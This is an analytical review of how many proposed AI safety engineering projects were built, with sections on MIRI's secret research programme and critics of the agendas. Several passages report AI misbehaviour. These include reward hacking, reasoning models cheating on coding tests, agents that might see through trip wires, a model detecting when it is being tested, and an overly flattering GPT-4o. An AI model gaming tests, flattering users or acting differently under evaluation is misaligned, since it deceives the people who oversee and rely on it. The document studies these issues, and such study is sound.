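MIRI worried that a better understanding of optimisation might help people build dangerous AI sooner. It gave interval arithmetic as an example of a discovery that would be safe to publish, because replacing a single rounded number with an upper and a lower limit makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Its example of a riskier discovery was probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a picture by itself but helped researchers invent programs that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which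 kind of discovery it would make.

It also said that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to consider in advance whether an idea would be risky to publish, and that explaining half-formed thoughts to outsiders took time. It expected substantial drawbacks. Recruitment and fundraising would be harder, and MIRI would get fewer useful criticisms from researchers elsewhere.

The policy even affected work on self-trust. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) had used the tiling agents problem to study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. In 2018 Soares reported a solution to the original version of the problem. He wrote that a paper would appear soon, "or, at least, eventually", but he was not putting much time into papers. Without the details, readers could not check whether the solution removed any of the difficulties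 that Kumar and Fallenstein had met.

#### "Largely failed"

In December 2019 MIRI described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. A year later, MIRI (2020) published a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares left open three explanations:

- MIRI had carried out the work badly.
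- The subject was inherently too difficult.
- The underlying theory was flawed.

Soares said slow progress was part of the reason for losing hope. MIRI thought it had limited time, so a project that might succeed eventually was not good enough. The programme had been difficult and risky from the start, because MIRI was looking for an alternative to a method that already worked well, and had just concluded that it might have less time than it had thought.

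Lack of money was probably not the main problem. MIRI planned a budget of $2.1 million to $2.5 million for 2017 and spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, though part of the increase came from moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. It received so much support in 2020 that it didn't hold a formal winter fundraiser. These figures cover all of MIRI's activities, so they don't show how much it spent on the programme, but MIRI described the programme as its largest focus of the preceding years.

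The work stopped gradually. Some staff left, some moved to other experiments, and others tried to rescue the original research. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. MIRI kept supporting the work on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022 while it looked for a better plan.

MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that its new top priority was public communication and policy change. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. A member of its communications team, replying to Roko (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

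### Can a private failure teach anyone anything?

Other researchers would draw a different lesson from each of Soares's explanations. Another team should try again if MIRI carried out good ideas badly, but not if the theory was wrong. If the subject was too hard, the decision might depend on how much time and how many people the next team had. To decide between these explanations, outsiders would need to see the code, or at least an account of what the researchers tried and where they got stuck.

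MIRI had recognised in 2018 that other people might waste time rediscovering results it kept to itself. They could also repeat its mistakes, and this risk mattered more once the programme had failed. It might be possible to describe a failed approach without revealing anything dangerous, but only MIRI could judge that.

MIRI's best defence is that it was pursuing what it called "deconfusion" and never set out to make a product. Deconfusion meant learning to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". MIRI's example was that even the best mathematicians in 1700 were confused about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, while a student can now learn to avoid the confusion. MIRI saw its earlier theory of logical induction, which describes how to assign sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, as a small step of this kind. Few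 engineers would use the theory, but a few years earlier nobody could have written one down.

On this view, a program is worth writing if the programmer learns from it that an idea makes no sense, even if nobody runs it again. That is a good answer to anyone who expected finished software. MIRI said its new methods would not sort pictures of cats any time soon.

This argument is a weaker defence of the programme as a whole. MIRI expected most of its impact to come from an understanding that it could eventually explain to AI developers, and it has not published such an explanation. MIRI also declared the programme a failure by its own standards. In 2020 it was considering whether to carry some of the ideas forward in another form, so some of what it learned may have influenced its later work, but outsiders can't tell how much.

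The Botworld project was far more informative for its size. Its grant was about half of one per cent of what MIRI spent in 2020, and it also ended without a working agent. But Kumar and Fallenstein published their code, a draft report, a list of the missing tools and an estimate of the remaining work, so someone who wanted to build the agent today would know where to start. The comparison slightly favours Botworld, because the project was meant to find out how difficult the agent would be to build, and getting stuck can help answer that.

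### Verdicts

Neither project is among the sixteen, because the plan for the Botworld agent came from a grant and MIRI did not publish the details of the private programme.

The self-modifying Botworld agent was started and then dropped, unless someone completed it after 2017. The general problem has become more important, since AI systems now help to develop their successors. But developers test those successors rather than asking for proofs, so Löb's obstacle has had little practical effect so far. The project produced some tools for theorem proving and a realistic estimate of the work involved.

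The private programme was also **started and dropped**. Soares confirmed this for the programme as a whole, but not for any particular piece of its software. MIRI chose an important problem, because gradient descent still produces systems that people struggle to understand, but there is no public evidence that the programme made it easier to solve.

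## How many proposals were carried out, and how does that compare?

Of the sixteen engineering projects in the nine agendas, researchers carried out two as proposed and eight in a changed form. They started one and dropped it. There is no public record that anyone attempted the other five.

| Proposal | Verdict | Main reason for the outcome | Problem, and whether it mattered | What the project contributed to |
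|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy world with vases (2016) | Built as proposed | Researchers needed somewhere to test side-effect penalties | Side effects: yes | Research |
| Suite of catastrophes (2016) | Changed form | OpenAI wanted a benchmark for constrained RL | Unsafe exploration: yes | Research, mainly in robotics |
| Delusion boxes (2016) | Changed form | Coding environments overtook the test bed | Reward hacking: yes | Little |
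| Atari-like games with glitches (2016) | Changed form (doubtful) | DeepMind made a similar game, perhaps independently | Reward hacking: yes | Little |
| Learning from rare rewards (2016) | Changed form | Two of its authors went on to feedback from people | Oversight: yes | Products, through RLHF |
| Speech recogniser that knows when it is unsure (2016) | Changed form | Researchers detected unfamiliar recordings instead | Distributional shift: yes | Research |
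| Agent that may have misheard (2016) | Never started | Nobody took it up | Distributional shift: yes | Nothing |
| Debates about a hidden photograph (2018) | Started and dropped | The authors came to prefer debates between experts | Oversight: yes | Nothing |
| Longer debates as a cure for bias (2018) | Never started (probably) | Nobody took it up | Oversight: yes | Nothing |
| Debates between trained AI systems (2018) | Changed form | Language models were too weak until about 2023 | Oversight: yes | Research |
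| Reward models for games with a hidden score (2018) | Changed form | Researchers moved from games to text | Oversight: yes | Products, through RLHF |
| Agents that help people judge agents (2018) | Changed form | OpenAI built only the first level | Oversight: yes | Research |
| Debates with people in every role (2019) | Built as proposed | It needed no capable AI | Oversight: yes | Research |
| IDA for mathematics (2019) | Never started (probably) | Nobody took it up, and reasoning models later overtook it | Oversight: yes | Nothing |
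| IDA for predicting what programs do (2019) | Never started (probably) | Nobody took it up, and language models learned to run ordinary programs | Oversight: yes | Nothing |
| IDA for deciding how much to compute (2019) | Never started (probably) | Nobody took it up, and reasoning models later overtook it | Oversight: yes | Nothing |

In the last column, "research" means that other researchers used the result, and "products" means that it changed systems the public uses.

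Of the 16 proposals, 2 (13%) were built as proposed. Including those built in a changed form raises the total to 10 (63%). The higher figure is probably closer to what the authors wanted. Amodei and colleagues, for example, offered the vase world as one of several "very simple experiments" to start from. But one of the 10 is uncertain, because DeepMind's boat race may resemble MIRI's glitchy games only by coincidence. If so, the total falls to 9.

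The share of proposals carried out varied widely between agendas. *Concrete Problems* proposed six projects, and researchers built five of them in some form. They also built both of DeepMind's, but only one of the three in the 2018 paper on debate and none of the three on IDA.

The column of yeses can overstate the proposals' success because many of them overlap. Ten of the sixteen address the same problem, how to supervise work that people can't easily check. The researchers therefore identified five important problems, which is a good record but a much smaller achievement than identifying sixteen. Both projects that reached products led to RLHF, so they also amount to one success.

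### How far to trust the tally

If these 16 proposals were a random sample from a large population, the small sample size would give wide 95% confidence intervals, about 39% to 82% for the lenient rate and 3% to 36% for the strict one.

These proposals aren't a random sample. They come from better-known agendas, and many of the people who wrote them worked at well-funded organisations and could build things themselves. A few people, such as Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote more than one of the agendas. Obscure proposals probably fared worse.

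Nobody appears to have published an audit of these proposals before, and no one else has checked this tally. The nearest equivalent is *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, whose data run to June 2026. It sorts 323 events, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, into 18 research directions. Some directions are growing, mainstream machine learning has absorbed others, and a few have faded.

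Reward modelling is the main example of absorption. The last event recorded separately for it was in 2017, but a keyword search for papers on RLHF and related methods found 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. A research direction can grow even when particular projects within it fail. Reward hacking, for instance, became a major subject, although the delusion boxes contributed little to it.

### Why projects stopped

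Nobody finished six of the sixteen projects. Four others from outside the nine agendas also stopped early: Google Brain's image contest, Ought's tests of factored cognition, the self-modifying Botworld agent and MIRI's private programme. The table shows how many of the ten stopped for each reason, and some projects appear more than once.

| Reason | Number of projects | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| The authors moved on, or nobody took the project up | 7 | Misheard speech, photograph debates, debates and bias, three IDA projects, image contest |
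| Larger models later reached the goal or removed the need for it | 3 | Three IDA projects |
| The idea itself ran into serious trouble | 2 | Factored cognition, MIRI's private programme |
| The work took far more effort than planned | 2 | Factored cognition, Botworld agent |
| Models were too weak at the time | 1 | Factored cognition |
| Secrecy hides much of the explanation | 1 | MIRI's private programme |

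The most common reason, "nobody took it up", is also the least informative, because it is the default when no one has given another explanation. For the misheard-speech world and the test of debate and bias, it adds little to the fact that no one has explained what happened. For the image contest, the reason "moved on" is a guess.

Larger models only partly explain why nobody carried out the mathematics project. The IDA projects appeared in 2019, and step-by-step reasoning became popular only in 2022. For about three years, a student with a modest budget could have tried the project without any sign that it was about to become obsolete. Reasoning models explain only why nobody took it up after that.

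Weak models caused delay more often than abandonment. Debate between AI systems had to wait for better models, but researchers did return to it.

Six of the sixteen projects were left unfinished. None of them is known to have stopped because an experiment showed that the idea was wrong, so most of them taught researchers nothing about whether the idea worked. The clearest negative result, the discovery of obfuscated arguments, came instead from the human debates that OpenAI ran.

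Of the ten projects that were built, five involved at least one author of the original proposal: rare rewards, the suite of catastrophes, reward models, agents that help people judge, and debates between people. Other people built the remaining five. To be built, a proposal needed someone who had their own reason to want the result. Alexander Turner, for example, needed a larger world to test a side-effect penalty he had invented. Nobody seems to have had a similar need for an agent that mishears people.

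### Other lists of ideas

Whether 63% is a good rate depends on what usually happens to research ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) studied this in a controlled experiment, described in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned each of 66 language processing researchers an idea from a topic the researcher had chosen. Some of the ideas came from human experts and others from a language model. The researchers had three months to carry out the idea and write a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method.

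Of the 66 people, 43 (65%) finished, after an average of 103 hours of work. Only one of the other 23 stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the rest stopped for personal reasons.

Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects from 1 to 10. The average overall score fell from 4.6 before the work to 4.0 after it for the human ideas, and from 5.4 to 3.4 for the AI ideas. The AI ideas' slightly lower final score could be due to chance, because there were so few projects.

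The completion rate in Si and colleagues' study is almost the same as the lenient rate for the agendas, but this is a coincidence. Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, assigned every idea to someone, and used only ideas expected to take three months or less. Nobody had to take up a proposal from an AI safety agenda, and anyone who did could change it freely.

Two of their other findings apply better here. Even with funding and a suitable task, about a third of the researchers dropped out for reasons unrelated to the idea, so it is unsurprising that unfunded proposals that nobody is responsible for disappear. Scores given before the work were also mostly weak predictors of scores given after it, so experts who read an agenda when it comes out may be poor judges of which experiments will turn out well.

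Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked at grants much closer to the agendas in time and subject, from a fund that supports work on AI risk and related causes. Sempere searched for public traces of 23 grants, worth about $800,000 in total, at least two years after the fund made them. Six had gone better than expected and five about as well as expected, for a total of 11 of 23 (48%). Six had gone worse, and Sempere found very little information about the other six.

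These grants are an imperfect comparison for the proposals. They had an owner and a budget from the start, which might have made them more likely to succeed than proposals left for anyone to take up. Sempere also judged them against expectations rather than by whether somebody built what was described, and some weren't engineering projects, such as a YouTube channel and a community centre in Moscow. Grantees who had already done similar work did noticeably better than the others.

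Sempere's experience is also a reason to be cautious about the five "never started" verdicts. Silence at first suggested failure, but some of the silent grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

| Group | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda proposals, strict reading | Somebody built the project as proposed | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Agenda proposals, lenient reading | Somebody built it, possibly in changed form | 10 of 16 (63%) |
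| Ideas assigned by Si and colleagues | The researcher finished the project | 43 of 66 (65%) |
| Grants reviewed by Sempere | The outcome met or beat expectations | 11 of 23 (48%) |

OpenAI's *Requests for Research*, a public list of problems from 2016 that anyone could try, would be the best match in form. OpenAI asked people who solved a problem to write up their solution and link to it from the list. In 2018 it published a second list, *Requests for Research 2.0*, and noted that the first had "resulted in several papers". It also mentioned two high-school students who worked on one of the requests at a hackathon.

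No one appears to have counted how many of this list's problems were solved, so we can't calculate a completion rate for it. OpenAI gave readers an incentive that most research agendas lack by telling them that solving such problems was a great way to get a job there. The list was still not well maintained. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/requests-for-research issues and pull requests* includes a user's complaint that the list's web page no longer worked.

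The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants would be another natural comparison. One supported Christiano while he was co-writing *Concrete Problems*, according to the paper's acknowledgements. Another paid for the Botworld work, which produced useful tools but no agent. We can't estimate the average outcome from two grants with such different results.

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. That tendency is hard to test here because *Concrete Problems* gave no schedules for its experiments. Christiano's over-optimistic timetable for work on language models and the unfinished Botworld agent both fit the pattern. But people tend to write about schedules that went wrong, so these cases don't show how common overruns were.

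### What the agendas left out

None of the sixteen projects covers three subjects that are now central to the field: jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse; whether a model has dangerous abilities; and whether it can detect that it is being tested.

Amodei and colleagues touched on most of this in 2016 without proposing any experiments on it. They mentioned language models in passing, as systems that might produce offensive text while confident that it was harmless. They listed "abuse" among related problems outside their scope, and in a footnote they imagined a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" system to break into a website. In the section on trip wires, they warned that a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" the trap, avoid it, and do harm in a less obvious way.

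Ten years later, the footnote and the warning both describe real systems. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step network-attack scenario, and GPT-5.5 did so the same month. The survey also describes an audit in which another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified the situation as a test in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts but in fewer than 1% of conversations with real users.

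Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is the largest omission when measured by the amount of later work. Amodei and colleagues listed it under "transparency", again as a related problem for other people to work on. Chris Olah, one of those colleagues, later became a leading figure in the field.

*Concrete Problems* left out misuse on purpose, because its subject was accidents, and it said that the neighbouring problems were urgent too. Its neglect of language models is also easy to understand. In June 2016, the month it appeared, OpenAI announced that one of its technical goals was a robot that could do basic housework, so the paper's fictional cleaning robot must have seemed a sensible guide to what was coming.

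Daniel Filan made a similar point in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews conducted with 17 experts in 2023 and 2024. He recalled that, not long before, many people had expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because everyone was excited about that breakthrough. He wondered whether people were now making the same mistake with language models.

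The excuse is weaker for the agendas of 2019, when GPT-2 was already available. But Ought tried GPT-2 on splitting questions that year, and it was not good enough. Researchers also lacked a suitable system for testing trip wires, because an agent that learned Atari games from pixels could not have recognized a trip wire as a test.

### What critics said

The first reactions to *Concrete Problems* were warm. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) called it "a milestone in setting concrete research objectives" and praised its focus on experiments. She was close to the work, since she had given the authors detailed feedback and later worked on side effects herself. The tally shows that people built most of the projects, which supports her on the narrow point that the objectives were concrete.

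#### Accidents and organisations

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the agenda's five problems with failures that had happened in practice. They concluded that it was a mistake to classify accidents by where the technical design fails, as the agenda does, because real failures mostly come from how companies, users and machines interact.

Their strongest evidence comes from two fatal crashes, which they discuss under safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to review how operators behaved but rarely used it, and US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of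 a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any time but had come to rely too much on the system.

On scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe described a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson that cost a Texas hospital $62 million over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and published studies. Regulators then approved an important new drug based on data from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines in response, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The hospital closed the project before any doctor had relied on the system to treat a patient.

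They also argued that harm can begin before an agent acts. Facial recognition requires millions of pictures of people's faces, and poorly paid workers label disturbing material. A penalty on an agent's actions can't prevent either harm.

Part of this criticism is clearly right. An off switch is useless if nobody is paying attention, and none of the sixteen projects studied whether a company would use the safeguards it had. OpenAI also released an overly flattering GPT-4o despite its own tests, which fits the criticism.

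The crashes, however, are weaker evidence against the agenda than they seem. Both cars failed to recognise what was in front of them, which is closer to distributional shift, one of the two problems that Raji and Dobbe did not examine. Neither car was exploring in Amodei and colleagues' sense, which means trying an action to find out what happens. Software that measured its own uncertainty might have braked or warned the driver earlier. An attentive operator might also have prevented the crash in Arizona, and there is no reason to work on only one of these safeguards.

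Raji and Dobbe also wanted researchers to find safety problems by studying real cases instead of speculating. Reward hacking is a partial answer to this criticism, because it began as a mostly theoretical concern and developers later ran into it without looking for it. But the criticism has continued since the agendas were published, and Dobbe (2025) made a similar one of the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

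#### Would companies have done it anyway?

Andrew Critch, who had spent two years writing a research agenda of his own, raised a different objection. He scored ten areas of AI research by how much they help to prevent human extinction or something comparably bad, and called the scores entirely subjective. The table shows the areas closest to the agendas, and one that the agendas left to others. The last three columns show how neglected he thought each area was in 2015 and 2020, and would be in 2030.

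| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Limiting side effects | 4/10 | 6/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Agent foundations | 3/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |

Critch did not expect robustness to become neglected, because companies need robust products and will pay for the research themselves. He thought this research would do more to prevent extinction if it considered settings with many agents. He also thought most alignment work concerns one person and one AI system, while the greatest dangers come from many people and many systems acting at once. He wanted researchers to develop methods for meeting rules that governments might one day impose, because a company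 can't easily claim that a rule is impossible to follow if a method for following it already exists.

On this view, the agendas' greatest success, RLHF, belongs to one of the least useful areas. The forecast about neglect has held up well so far, given the number of RLHF papers now published each year. But commercial demand evidently doesn't solve every problem, since companies had good reason to build a speech recogniser that warns users about doubtful passages and still haven't made a reliable one. By Critch's argument about rules, such a recogniser might deserve more than one point, because once one existed, regulators could require that kind of warning in hospitals or courts.

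#### Too much theory?

Nine of the 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, and four of the interviewees thought this was also true of its research. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said the theory-only projects of the past "did not work that well". Evan Hubinger said there had been little else to do, because no capable general-purpose models existed to experiment on. He thought all the best work was now empirical.

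No one from MIRI took part, so it had no chance to answer the criticism from several interviewees. The tally partly supports both sides. Experiments were clearly possible in 2016, since researchers soon ran most of those proposed in *Concrete Problems*. But they used small agents in small environments, and few of the methods they tested are in use today, which supports Hubinger's view that empirical work was less rewarding then.

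### What the field works on now

Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety every year, collected about 800 links to work from the year ending in November 2025 and grouped them by research agenda. Some of its headings clearly match one of the sixteen projects, but most of the larger ones don't.

| Heading in the 2025 review | Outputs listed | Closest of the sixteen projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (splitting a network's activity into simpler features) | 44 | None |
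| Reverse engineering of networks | 33 | None |
| Control (getting safe work from a model that may be hostile) | 22 | None |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 18 | None |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 17 | None |
| Emergent misalignment (narrow bad training that spreads) | 17 | None |
| Adjusting models after their initial training | 16 | Reward models |
| RL safety | 11 | Delusion boxes |
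| Mild optimisation | 4 | Games with glitches |

The greatest change is in interpretability. The headings that cover the insides of models list about 200 outputs in total, although some work may appear under more than one heading. Tests of models are also now numerous enough to have their own top-level section. None of the sixteen projects was in either subject.

Counts of papers understate the agendas' influence on work inside companies. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 people work full-time on improving models by adjusting their outputs, most of them in company teams that publish little. Much of that work descends from reward modelling. The more ambitious research on oversight has had less stable support. In 2023, OpenAI promised an oversight team a fifth of its computing power, but it disbanded the team in May 2024, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*.

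The people who set priorities have also changed. Researchers and non-profits wrote most of the early agendas. In the *Genealogy*'s data, government bodies account for none of the events up to 2013 and 24% of those since 2024. Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a May 2026 meeting that Singapore organised partly to persuade governments and companies to invest more in safety research.

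The early emphasis on reinforcement learning (RL) looks less dated than it did a few years ago, when language models took over the field and many people concluded that safety theory written for RL agents had lost its relevance. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* presents the case that this theory is still relevant, without fully endorsing it. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 are trained with more RL than earlier chatbots were, so the old worries about RL may apply to them. The best evidence for this is that reasoning models have cheated on coding tests.
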